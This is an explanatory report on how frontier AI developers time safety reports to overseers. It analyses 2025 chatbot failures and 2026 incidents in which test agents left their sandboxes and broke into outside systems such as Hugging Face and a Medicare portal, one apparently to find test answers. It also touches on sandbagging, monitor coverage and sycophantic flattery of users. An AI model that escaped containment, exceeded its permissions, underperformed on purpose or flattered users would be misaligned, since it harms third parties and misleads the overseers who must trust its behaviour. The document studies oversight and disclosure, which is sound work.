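# Periodic and event-driven reporting of AI safety metrics to oversight bodies

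## What developers report, and the two ways of timing it

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are usually called frontier developers, and laws define them by the computing power used to train a model and sometimes also by revenue. Frontier developers report information about the safety of their models to oversight bodies, which are regulators, government institutes or independent evaluators with a duty to scrutinize it. A developer can report on fixed dates or when a particular event occurs. The choice affects how soon outsiders learn of a problem, how much work reporting takes, and which problems outsiders never learn about.

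Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, made an early case for such reporting to governments. They proposed that developers report evaluation results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents, including near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). They left the timing open. Reports could be due a set number of days before or after a model's release, or when the model passed a threshold of capability or risk, which they suspected would be harder to define. California and the European Union have since adopted rules that require reports both on set dates and when certain events occur (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). New York's version takes effect in January 2027.

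### Three examples of a safety metric

A safety metric is a repeated measurement related to risk. Repeating the measurement lets an overseer look for changes, which a single test before release cannot show.

The most familiar example is an evaluation score. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks, and a model's score on it indicates how much AI research the model could do on its own. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to report such scores for the models they use in-house, because a jump would show outsiders that the risk has changed. They concede that the best models may soon reach the top scores on these tests, after which the results would reveal little. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) say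 in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that any argument from low scores has to take this into account.

A rate of harmful outputs measures how often a model in use breaks the developer's rules, for example in one response in a thousand. Nobody can read all the traffic, so developers run classifiers, which are programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers: real-time filters, slower and heavier classifiers for the conversations those filters flag, and a periodic review of pooled logs. The reliability of the resulting rate depends on how much of the traffic is monitored. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two of the cases it disclosed. Estimating a total from such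 a count would require multiplying by five and assuming that the monitored fifth was typical.

The third example is a count of unauthorized actions by agents, which are models that act on their own through software tools. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, or about 8 percent, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet. There were 19 such actions in all, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The figure applies only to that set-up because, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains, the institute had deliberately switched internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. The count is still usable because the total number of runs is known. Lemieux and Abouzeid say that developers' own disclosures tend to lack this denominator, and they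 argue that a reporting regime needs a count of the contained cases as well as the failures.

### Who receives the data, and why the developer usually knows first

Some proposals would give different information to different recipients. Kolt and colleagues would send details of training only to governments, but would share information on risks, incidents and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing a high-level summary and sending the sensitive details privately to regulators such as California's Office of Emergency Services or to evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

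All of these recipients know less than the developers do. Developers know which safety problems arose in development and how their models scored in internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both among the facts that policymakers lack. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds the logs of what users asked and what models answered. The gap is widest for internal use, meaning use of a model inside the developer's own company, which can happen before a public release or without one. Once a model is public, users complain, researchers probe it and competitors study it, so a regulator hears something even if the company doesn't report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that an internal model produces none of these signals. Delaney and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. An early version was in use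 at the company from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public announcement on April 7. A period that short can fall between two quarterly reports.

Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in commercial AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the cases. Outsiders sometimes find incident activity before the company does. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Transluce, an independent laboratory, used public traces to move the earliest known activity in the 2026 agent incidents from May back to March.

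### Measuring and reporting are separate acts

A periodic report is due on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has happened, while an event-driven notice is due when a defined event occurs or a threshold is crossed. That event or threshold is called the trigger. Some triggers need no judgment. For example, smallpox is always notifiable under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) takes as a model.

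Neither definition fixes how often the developer measures. A developer may compute its rate of harmful outputs every hour and report every quarter, which over 90 days makes 2,160 measurements and one report. Suppose the usual rate is 0.1 percent, a faulty update pushes it to 5 percent for six hours, and traffic is steady. The quarterly average is then

(2,154 × 0.1% + 6 × 5%) / 2,160 ≈ 0.114%

The developer's log shows a fiftyfold jump, but an overseer who receives only the average has no reason to ask about it. This is a transient failure, meaning one that begins and ends between two scheduled measurements or reports.

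Infrequent testing can also miss such failures. If a developer runs a test every 30 days and a failure starts at a random moment and lasts three days, the chance that a test falls within it is 3/30, or one in ten. (In general it is d/T, for a failure of length d and an interval T longer than d.) If the log has no trace of the failure, more frequent reports won't help, and the developer has to test more often. If the log contains the jump but the report averages it away, more testing won't help, and the developer has to report the peak alongside the average or have the jump itself trigger a notice.

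### One failure, from occurrence to response

An imaginary case shows where delays can arise between an incident and a regulator's response. On June 1, an agent that maintains a developer's internal software finds an employee's password in a log file and uses it to access another company's server. It keeps accessing the server until June 4, when a routine password change locks it out. On June 11, an engineer working through a backlog of monitoring alerts sees what the agent did. The safety team discusses the incident and judges it serious on June 15. The developer notifies the regulator on June 16, and on June 18 the regulator asks for the logs and warns the other company.

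The detection delay is the time between the event and when the developer discovers it, here ten days. The notification delay is the time from discovery to notice, here five days. The regulator learned of the failure fifteen days after it began and twelve days after it ended. Requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the fifteen-day delay by only four days. Detection can take far longer than ten days. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI's statement that its review of agent activity logs from 2026 "will take months to complete".

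A reporting clock consists of the time allowed for a notice and the moment from which that time runs. People tend to argue about the length and pass over the starting point, which can matter more. Give the imaginary developer three days:

| Clock runs from | Notice due | The notice of June 16 is |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence (June 1) | June 4 | twelve days late, and nobody at the company could have met the deadline |
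| Discovery (June 11) | June 14 | two days late |
| Finding of seriousness (June 15) | June 18 | two days early |

The choice of starting point also changes developers' incentives. A deadline that runs from when an event occurs penalizes slow detection, but also penalizes companies for not reporting things they could not yet know. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that looks less carefully has fewer deadlines to meet. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar concern, warning that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from rigorous testing. If the deadline runs from a finding that the event is serious, the developer can postpone it by continuing to deliberate.

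"Discovery" could mean the first automated alert or the time when an engineer confirmed that the alert was real. Sidhu and colleagues describe alert volumes large enough to make the gap between the two considerable. They note that the European Commission's draft reporting template includes fields for the start date, end date and date of detection without formally defining any of them.

Most proposals count the deadline from when a company discovers an incident, and try to allow time that matches what the company can know when it reports. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes 24 hours, while acknowledging that a provider may understand little about the incident by then. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) would scale the deadline by severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. This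 makes the judgment of severity very important, but few governments have said how to make it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no instrument outside the EU and its member states that ties a defined level of severity to a deadline, and none that imposes a binding duty to report near misses.

The developer making this judgment also has a stake in it. Reporting a serious incident can damage the developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits, and the developer controls "the record, the labels, and the timing", as Lemieux and Abouzeid put it. One way to make honest reporting less risky is to remove the threat of punishment, as India's guidelines do for reports to a national AI incident database.

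### The trade-off, and the backstop

For internal models, Charnock and colleagues say that a fixed reporting schedule is probably simpler to enforce and easier to verify. Reports triggered by significant changes could give the overseer more information, but they could strain the developer's staff and they rely on the developer to monitor itself.

Much of the advantage of scheduled reporting is that the regulator can tell when a report is missing. If a quarterly report is due on June 30 and nothing arrives, the regulator knows on July 1 that something is wrong, even if it is only a paperwork problem. If no event-driven notice arrives, the regulator cannot tell whether nothing happened, the developer missed the event, or the developer saw it and decided that it did not require a notice.

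Periodic reporting is slower. If an event happens at a random point in a 90-day quarter, the next report comes 45 days later on average, and up to 90. In the imaginary case above, a report on June 30 would have reached the regulator two weeks after the actual notice, which is tolerable. If the agent had started on June 25, the developer would have discovered it on July 5, just after the June 30 report, and the regulator would have read about it on September 30, 97 days after it began. An event-driven notice with the same delays as before would have arrived on July 10.

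The usual approach combines event-driven reports with a backstop, a periodic report that falls due if no trigger has produced one first. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a developer's use of its internal models changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Delaney and colleagues want an update when new facts undermine the developer's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. They also keep a quarterly report because many changes, each too small to trigger an update, can add up to a large change in risk. A backstop limits how long a developer can go without reporting, but it protects against dishonesty less than it appears to, because the company that decided an event did not warrant a notice also writes the quarterly report.

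Arrangements of schedules and triggers can be compared on timeliness, burden, coverage of short failures, and whether the overseer can check compliance. Timeliness should be measured from when the event occurs, so that slow discovery counts as delay even if the developer then reports promptly. Reporting burdens both developers and overseers. Charnock and colleagues expect the developer's burden to come mostly from setting up the system, with later reports taking fairly little effort for companies that already write model documentation, but they did not measure this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a growing volume of reports could overload regulators, and a duty to report near misses would add to that volume. Coverage of short failures depends on the interval between measurements and on what the developer does after detecting a spike.

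A schedule lets anyone check whether a report arrived on time, but an overseer needs some access to the developer's models, logs or staff to check whether the report is true. Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate its risks if overseers lack this access, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because published commitments leave a written record to hold the company to. They also point to a 2026 exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. This let an outside evaluator assess the risks of internal use across several companies for the first time.

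## Short-lived chatbot failures in 2025: what a quarterly report would have caught

In 2025 OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each made changes that caused a chatbot to misbehave, undid them within hours or weeks, and published an account of what happened. The accounts contain enough dates and figures to work out roughly what an oversight body would have learned from a quarterly report. But the companies wrote these accounts themselves, and outside reporting casts doubt on some of the dates.

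### OpenAI's sycophantic update, April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. On April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday, April 27, could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On April 29, chief executive Sam Altman said that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025). The update was fully live for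 about four days, the last one or two in a milder form.

OpenAI did not report what share of users were affected. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, which is a rough upper limit on how many could have encountered the new behavior.

The update had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a Khaleej Times reprint of New York Times reporting, users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems.

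Some employees had doubts before the release. OpenAI says that a few expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports instead that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic and that management released it anyway. In both accounts, the company let good metrics outweigh the testers' impressions.

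Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to announce even small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

The four days may have been the worst part of a much longer problem. The Decoder reports that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so it is debatable when the failure ended. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025) reports that one of the first warning signs came in March, weeks before the update, when Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

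### xAI's Grok posts, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that feeds into Grok and accidentally added old instructions to its input, including one telling it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot on X about 16 hours after the update, on the afternoon of July 8.

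The failure may have started earlier. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that xAI had already changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to the Daily Dot, users found strange replies going back to July 5. If those replies were part of the same failure, it lasted about three days.

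It is unclear whether xAI or its users first noticed Grok's bad responses. xAI says it observed them on the morning of July 8 and began investigating at once. But in its first public statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI said it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited X's users with helping it respond quickly. In its later apology, reported in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI also thanked users for feedback that identified the abuse.

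xAI had promised better monitoring less than two months before. In May, after an unauthorized change to the prompt made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company said that it was setting up a 24/7 team to catch bad answers that automated systems had missed. VentureBeat reproduced the promise in full. In July the faulty update still ran overnight before, by xAI's own account, anyone there saw its effects.

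xAI traced the July failure to code outside the underlying language model, so tests of the model alone could not have found it. The company says that it also tests the complete bot before releasing changes. Either this update skipped those tests or the tests did not resemble what users would actually post. Afterwards xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It gave no count of harmful posts and no share of users who saw them.

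### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

The Claude failures were less dramatic, and most people would call them problems of quality rather than safety. They are useful here because Anthropic published more figures than the other two companies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software that runs Claude for users.

| Fault | Dates | Known extent |
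|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4 | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to 28 (Opus 4.1 and Opus 4) or September 2 (Sonnet 4) | No share given |
| Errors in choosing the next word | August 25 or 26 to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) or September 12 (Opus 3) | No share given |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long texts. On August 29, a routine change in how it spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to them by mistake, and the worst hour came on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, but it did not reach every platform until September 18. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some were affected much more than others because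 follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

The corrupted output included Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. It seems to have lasted 56.5 hours in Opus 4.1. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an Anthropic notice that dates a fault in that model from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 UTC on August 28. The dates of the word-choice fault are less certain. The postmortem gives two start dates, and Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) lists what appears to be the same fault as running from August 26 to September 5.

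Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, so the routing fault took about three weeks to detect. Willison observes that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded, which makes the hesitation easier to understand.

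Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks throughout, and it tests changes on small groups of users before a full release. These tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a correct answer. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

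Similar problems recurred within months. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse between March 4 and April 20, 2026. They lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, and at first neither evaluations nor employees' own use reproduced the problems. Broader evaluations later showed that the last change, an instruction to keep answers short, caused a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) reports that employees had been using different builds from the public one. It also describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her findings, but the symptoms largely match.

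### The chance that a scheduled test meets a failure

Suppose that a developer runs a test every T days and that each test takes w days. A failure that lasts d days and starts at a random moment will overlap with the test if it starts at any point from d days before the test begins until the test ends. That is a span of d + w days in every T, so the probability of an overlap is

P = (d + w) / T, or 1 if d + w is greater than T.

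The simpler d/T in the introduction treats the test as instantaneous. With a test that takes one day, the 2025 failures give these results:

| Failure | Length | Quarterly test (T = 91) | Weekly test (T = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's posts | 16 hours | 2% | 24% |
| Corrupted output, Opus 4.1 | 56.5 hours | 4% | 48% |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 4 days | 5% | 71% |
| Claude's misrouted requests | 30 days | 34% | 100% |

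A developer that tested once a quarter would almost certainly have missed the Grok failure, and would probably have missed even the month-long fault in Claude. Even if Grok's failure is dated from July 5, a quarterly test would have had only about a 5% chance of catching it. Weekly testing would be much more likely to catch such failures, but it would still miss one like Grok's three times out of four.

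These percentages favor the tests because they count any overlap, however brief. When a 16-hour failure overlaps with a one-day test, the overlap averages 9.6 hours (dw/(d + w)), so on average more than half of the test would still have run on a healthy system.

The chance of detecting a failure is the probability that a test overlaps with it, multiplied by the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that a test run during the failure will show it. For GPT-4o, sensitivity was close to zero because none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Running the same tests weekly or even hourly would have produced more good results. If the milder sycophancy of the spring counts as part of the same failure, timing matters even less, because a quarterly test will eventually overlap with a failure that lasts for months.

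Low sensitivity would also make the routing fault hard to detect. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right. Chance alone would move its score by about 1.3 percentage points between runs (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000)). If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong server and all of them got wrong answers, the score would fall by 0.64 points, which is about half the normal variation, so nobody would notice it.

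In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the same pessimistic assumption gives a drop of 12.8 points, which is easy to detect. But Claude often recovered from its mistakes. If misrouting lowered the chance of a correct answer by only ten points, the drop in the worst hour would be 1.6 points, which is again hard to tell from chance. These estimates assume that the test questions pass through the same servers as users' requests. A test on a separate system would not detect a routing fault, which is presumably why Anthropic decided to test continuously on its live systems.

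The formula's assumption of a random start is too pessimistic in one respect. Each of these failures followed a change the company had made, so the company could have tested after every change instead of waiting for a set date. A test run then would be certain to overlap with any fault that appeared immediately. It might well have caught Grok's posts and the stray Thai characters, but it would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI's pre-release tests had already missed. It would have caught the worst of the routing fault only if Anthropic had thought a routine traffic change worth testing.

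### How averaging shrinks a spike

As with the faulty update in the introduction, a quarterly average would have hidden most of Grok's failure. Imagine that xAI had measured the rate of hateful posts by Grok every hour, and that the rate rose to thirty times its normal level for 16 hours. (The thirtyfold rise is invented, since xAI published no rates.) A quarter of 91 days has 2,184 hours. With steady traffic, the quarterly average relative to normal is

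1 + (30 − 1) × 16 / 2,184 ≈ 1.21.

The quarterly report would show the worst failure in the product's history as a 21% rise, which a reader could easily attribute to a change in what people were asking about.

Reporting the worst day as well as the average would fix this, and so would reporting how often the rate crossed a fixed threshold. The table compares the three measures for some imaginary failures, with the normal rate set at 1 and the threshold at 10.

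| Failure | Quarterly average | Worst day | Threshold crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times normal for 16 hours | 1.21 | 20 | 1 |
| 30 times normal for 4 days | 2.27 | 30 | 1 |
| Twice normal for 30 days | 1.33 | 2 | 0 |

The average is higher for the month of mildly bad behavior than for the 16 hours of terrible behavior, so an overseer who received only averages would worry about the wrong one. But the worst day and the number of threshold crossings don't reveal the mild, month-long failure well, which resembles the early weeks of Claude's routing fault. A lower threshold would catch it but cause more false alarms. A weekly or monthly average would also make it easier to see, and takes almost no extra work if the developer has hourly data.

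A single fault can produce dozens of threshold crossings if the failure rate hovers around the threshold, while a steady failure that lasts four days produces only one. The count is more informative if the developer also reports how long the rate stayed above the threshold.

Anthropic's figures show how far a quarterly average can fall below the peak. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted was 0.8% for 24 days, then between 0.8% and 16% for six more. Assuming steady traffic and ignoring the slow rollout of the fix, the average over a 91-day quarter was between 0.3% and 1.3%. The share in the worst hour, 16%, was at least twelve times that average.

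What a report counts also matters. Anthropic could have accurately reported either that the fault initially affected 0.8% of requests or that it eventually affected about 30% of Claude Code users. Both figures can be true because people send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one error. This is only an illustration, since the real rate varied and follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. An overseer would want both figures, because the share of requests can make a widespread fault look negligible, and the share of users doesn't show how many bad answers each user received.

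Averaging across different kinds of hardware creates the same difficulty. The corrupted output came only from servers with one type of chip, and Amazon's and Google's cloud customers never saw it. A single figure for all of Claude would have included the unaffected traffic and made the fault look smaller.

### How long an overseer would have waited

After a failure, an overseer waits on average half a reporting period (T/2) for the period to end, then waits for the developer to prepare the report. With a 91-day quarter and an assumed 30 days of preparation, the average wait is 45.5 + 30 = 75.5 days, and it can be as long as 121 days.

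The dates in the last column come from applying the same assumption to the calendar quarters of 2025. The middle column shows when each company voluntarily published a detailed account.

| Failure | Start | Company's account | Quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | April 24 | May 2 (8 days) | July 30 (97 days) |
| Grok's posts | July 7 | July 11 (4 days) | October 30 (115 days) |
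| Claude's misrouted requests | August 5 | September 17 (43 days) | October 30 (86 days) |

In all three cases, the public had an explanation weeks or months before a regulator would have received a quarterly report. Anthropic's account was the slowest, mostly because the faults took so long to find. Before that, a short status notice on September 9 had given the dates of the routing fault, which began 35 days earlier.

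Shorter reporting periods are of limited help with failures this brief. Weekly reports that take two days to prepare would arrive an average of 5.5 days after a failure began, by which time both Grok and GPT-4o were back to normal. That is too late to help stop the failure, though a report could still help an overseer investigate it or prevent a repeat.

The comparison makes voluntary disclosure look somewhat better than it is, because these failures were hard to hide. The companies had to say something because Grok's posts were public and users of ChatGPT and Claude were complaining online.

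### Failures nobody measured, and failures lost in the average

GPT-4o's sycophancy is the clearest case of a failure that a quarterly report would have missed because nobody was measuring it. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this contributed to the problem, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It relied on users' reactions again when it decided to launch the update. A quarterly report on user satisfaction would have made the update look like an improvement.

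OpenAI has something close to a periodic public report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results that the company says it will update "periodically". According to Investing.com's *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking*, the page initially covered harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), hallucinations, and whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict. It did not cover sycophancy. A report with fixed categories will miss new kinds of failure, however often the developer updates it.

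Nobody measured Claude's corrupted output either, although a simple check for unexpected characters could have found it. Anthropic later worked out what share of requests the routing fault had sent to the wrong servers in a particular hour, so its records must have contained the data, but nobody seems to have been tracking that share at the time. Even if someone had been, a quarterly average of about 1% would have given an overseer little reason to ask about August 31.

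Grok's posts could belong to either group, depending on what xAI was recording. If xAI relied on occasional tests, a quarterly test had a 2% chance of coinciding with the failure. If it was counting hateful posts continuously, the data would have shown the spike within an hour or two, but the quarterly average would have hidden it. In that case, a better summary would have been enough to reveal the failure, and an automatic notice when the rate crossed a threshold could have reached an overseer while the bot was still posting.

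In all three cases, user complaints helped the company find the problem, and for Claude they were the main evidence for weeks. This suggests that developers' reports should include the number and subject of complaints, since people complain about things that no test covers. But complaints are noisy, as Anthropic found, and the public can't complain about a model that is only used internally. A developer that made the same mistakes with such a model would have to rely on its own employees to notice them, as some OpenAI employees did when they felt something was wrong with GPT-4o before its release.

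## The agent incidents of 2026: how long it took to notify those affected

Users saw the chatbot failures of 2025 and complained within days or weeks. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that agents in internal tests had acted without permission on outsiders' systems. Most of those outsiders did not notice, so they depended on the developer to tell them, which took about three months in the cases with the best-documented dates.

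### The incidents and their dates

The best-known incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking other computers, and had confined the models to a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, because they reasoned that it might hold the test answers. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to July 11–13.

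About three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent was looking up public spending on medicine for an internal test. It viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, but no individual's health or financial data.

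Anthropic's most serious incidents came from a configuration mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's prompts told Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access, when the connection was open. The models then broke into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

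In October, Anthropic disclosed some milder cases. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but found the real form and submitted it. In all, Anthropic's agents sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the department processed none of them. Another model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Google confirmed around September 19 that a test of its Gemini model in May had also affected outside systems.

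| Incident | Occurrence | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Victim found it first | Date unknown | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 18 or 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10 (the victim was a government agency) | September 24 |
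| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27 (two of the three) | Unknown | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Date unknown | Unknown | September |
| Google, Gemini test | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About September 19 |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May 2026 and August (year disputed) | Late September | October 8 | October 8 (State Department), October 9 (White House) | October 9 |
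| Anthropic, Philadelphia tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 7 (police), October 9 (White House) | October 9 |

Sources disagree on the year in which Anthropic's AI agent filed most of its 20 US visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and the last to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. Other outlets, such as Poland's TVN24 in *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, give the months without a year. If 2025 is right, the first 19 applications went unnoticed for over a year.

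### Detection took longer than notification

The next table splits each case into detection delay and notification delay, which ends when the victim heard about the incident. Where the sources give only a month, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delays. "Late September" means September 21 to 30.

| Incident | Detection delay | Notification delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | None (the victim already knew) | – |
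| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 88 to 117 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | 6 to 8 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini test | Unknown | Unknown | 111 to 141 days to publication |
| Visa application of May | 113 to 152 days | 8 to 17 days | 130 to 160 days |
| Visa applications of August | 3 to 9 weeks if 2026, about 13 months if 2025 | 8 to 17 days | 5 to 10 weeks, or about 14 months |
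| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

Where both delays can be dated, detection probably took longer than notification. In the Philadelphia case, detection took 72 of the 81 days before notice. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have brought notice forward by eight days in that case, by two days for the three organizations in the Anthropic case, and by 28 days for Medicare. Even under that rule, Australia would have learned of the break-in 55 days after it happened.

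The nine-day figure for Hugging Face may make OpenAI look faster than it was. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, at least 41 days before the attack. Reuters has also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. Detecting irregular activity is not the same as discovering an attack, and outsiders can't tell how alarming the activity looked at the time. But if OpenAI had been required to report near misses, an overseer might have learned of a problem before the agents reached Hugging Face.

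### The Medicare case, day by day

The Medicare case has the fullest record because an Australian senator asked for the government's correspondence and the minister released almost 100 pages of it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from those emails and text messages.

The agent broke into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, eastern Australian time. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, just under 83 days later, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. An earlier report, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, dates the break-in to June 18, probably because it was still June 18 in California. Counting from that date gives 84 days, but this combines a California date for the break-in with an Australian date for the email.

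UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, a summary of Guardian reporting, says OpenAI notified the government in mid-September, but the released emails are better evidence. "Mid-September" may refer to September 15, when the agency confirmed the weakness in its portal and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Counting to that date would make the total 88 days.

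| Step | Date | Days since the previous step | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the incident internally | By August 12 | Up to 54 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | September 10 | At least 29 | 83 |
| Staff find the email | September 11 | 1 | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | September 15 | 4 | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | September 19 | 4 | 92 |
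| The prime minister announces it | September 24 | 5 | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found it about 35 hours later, during their daily check of the mailbox the next afternoon. A weekend followed. Staff rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing for the minister said it had no regulatory implications. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which is responsible for scrutinizing AI systems, learned of the incident nine days after the email. Earlier that day, someone in the minister's office had texted the agency's security chief to ask whether he had involved the institute, and he replied that he hadn't.

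A direct line to the right office might have saved the first day and a half, and a rule that every agent incident goes to the AI Safety Institute would have saved most of the nine days. A faster email from OpenAI would not have prevented these delays. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about both how long OpenAI took and how it delivered the news.

Government officials worried that OpenAI would publicly announce the breach before they were ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A government that is notified early may therefore have its own reasons to delay public disclosure.

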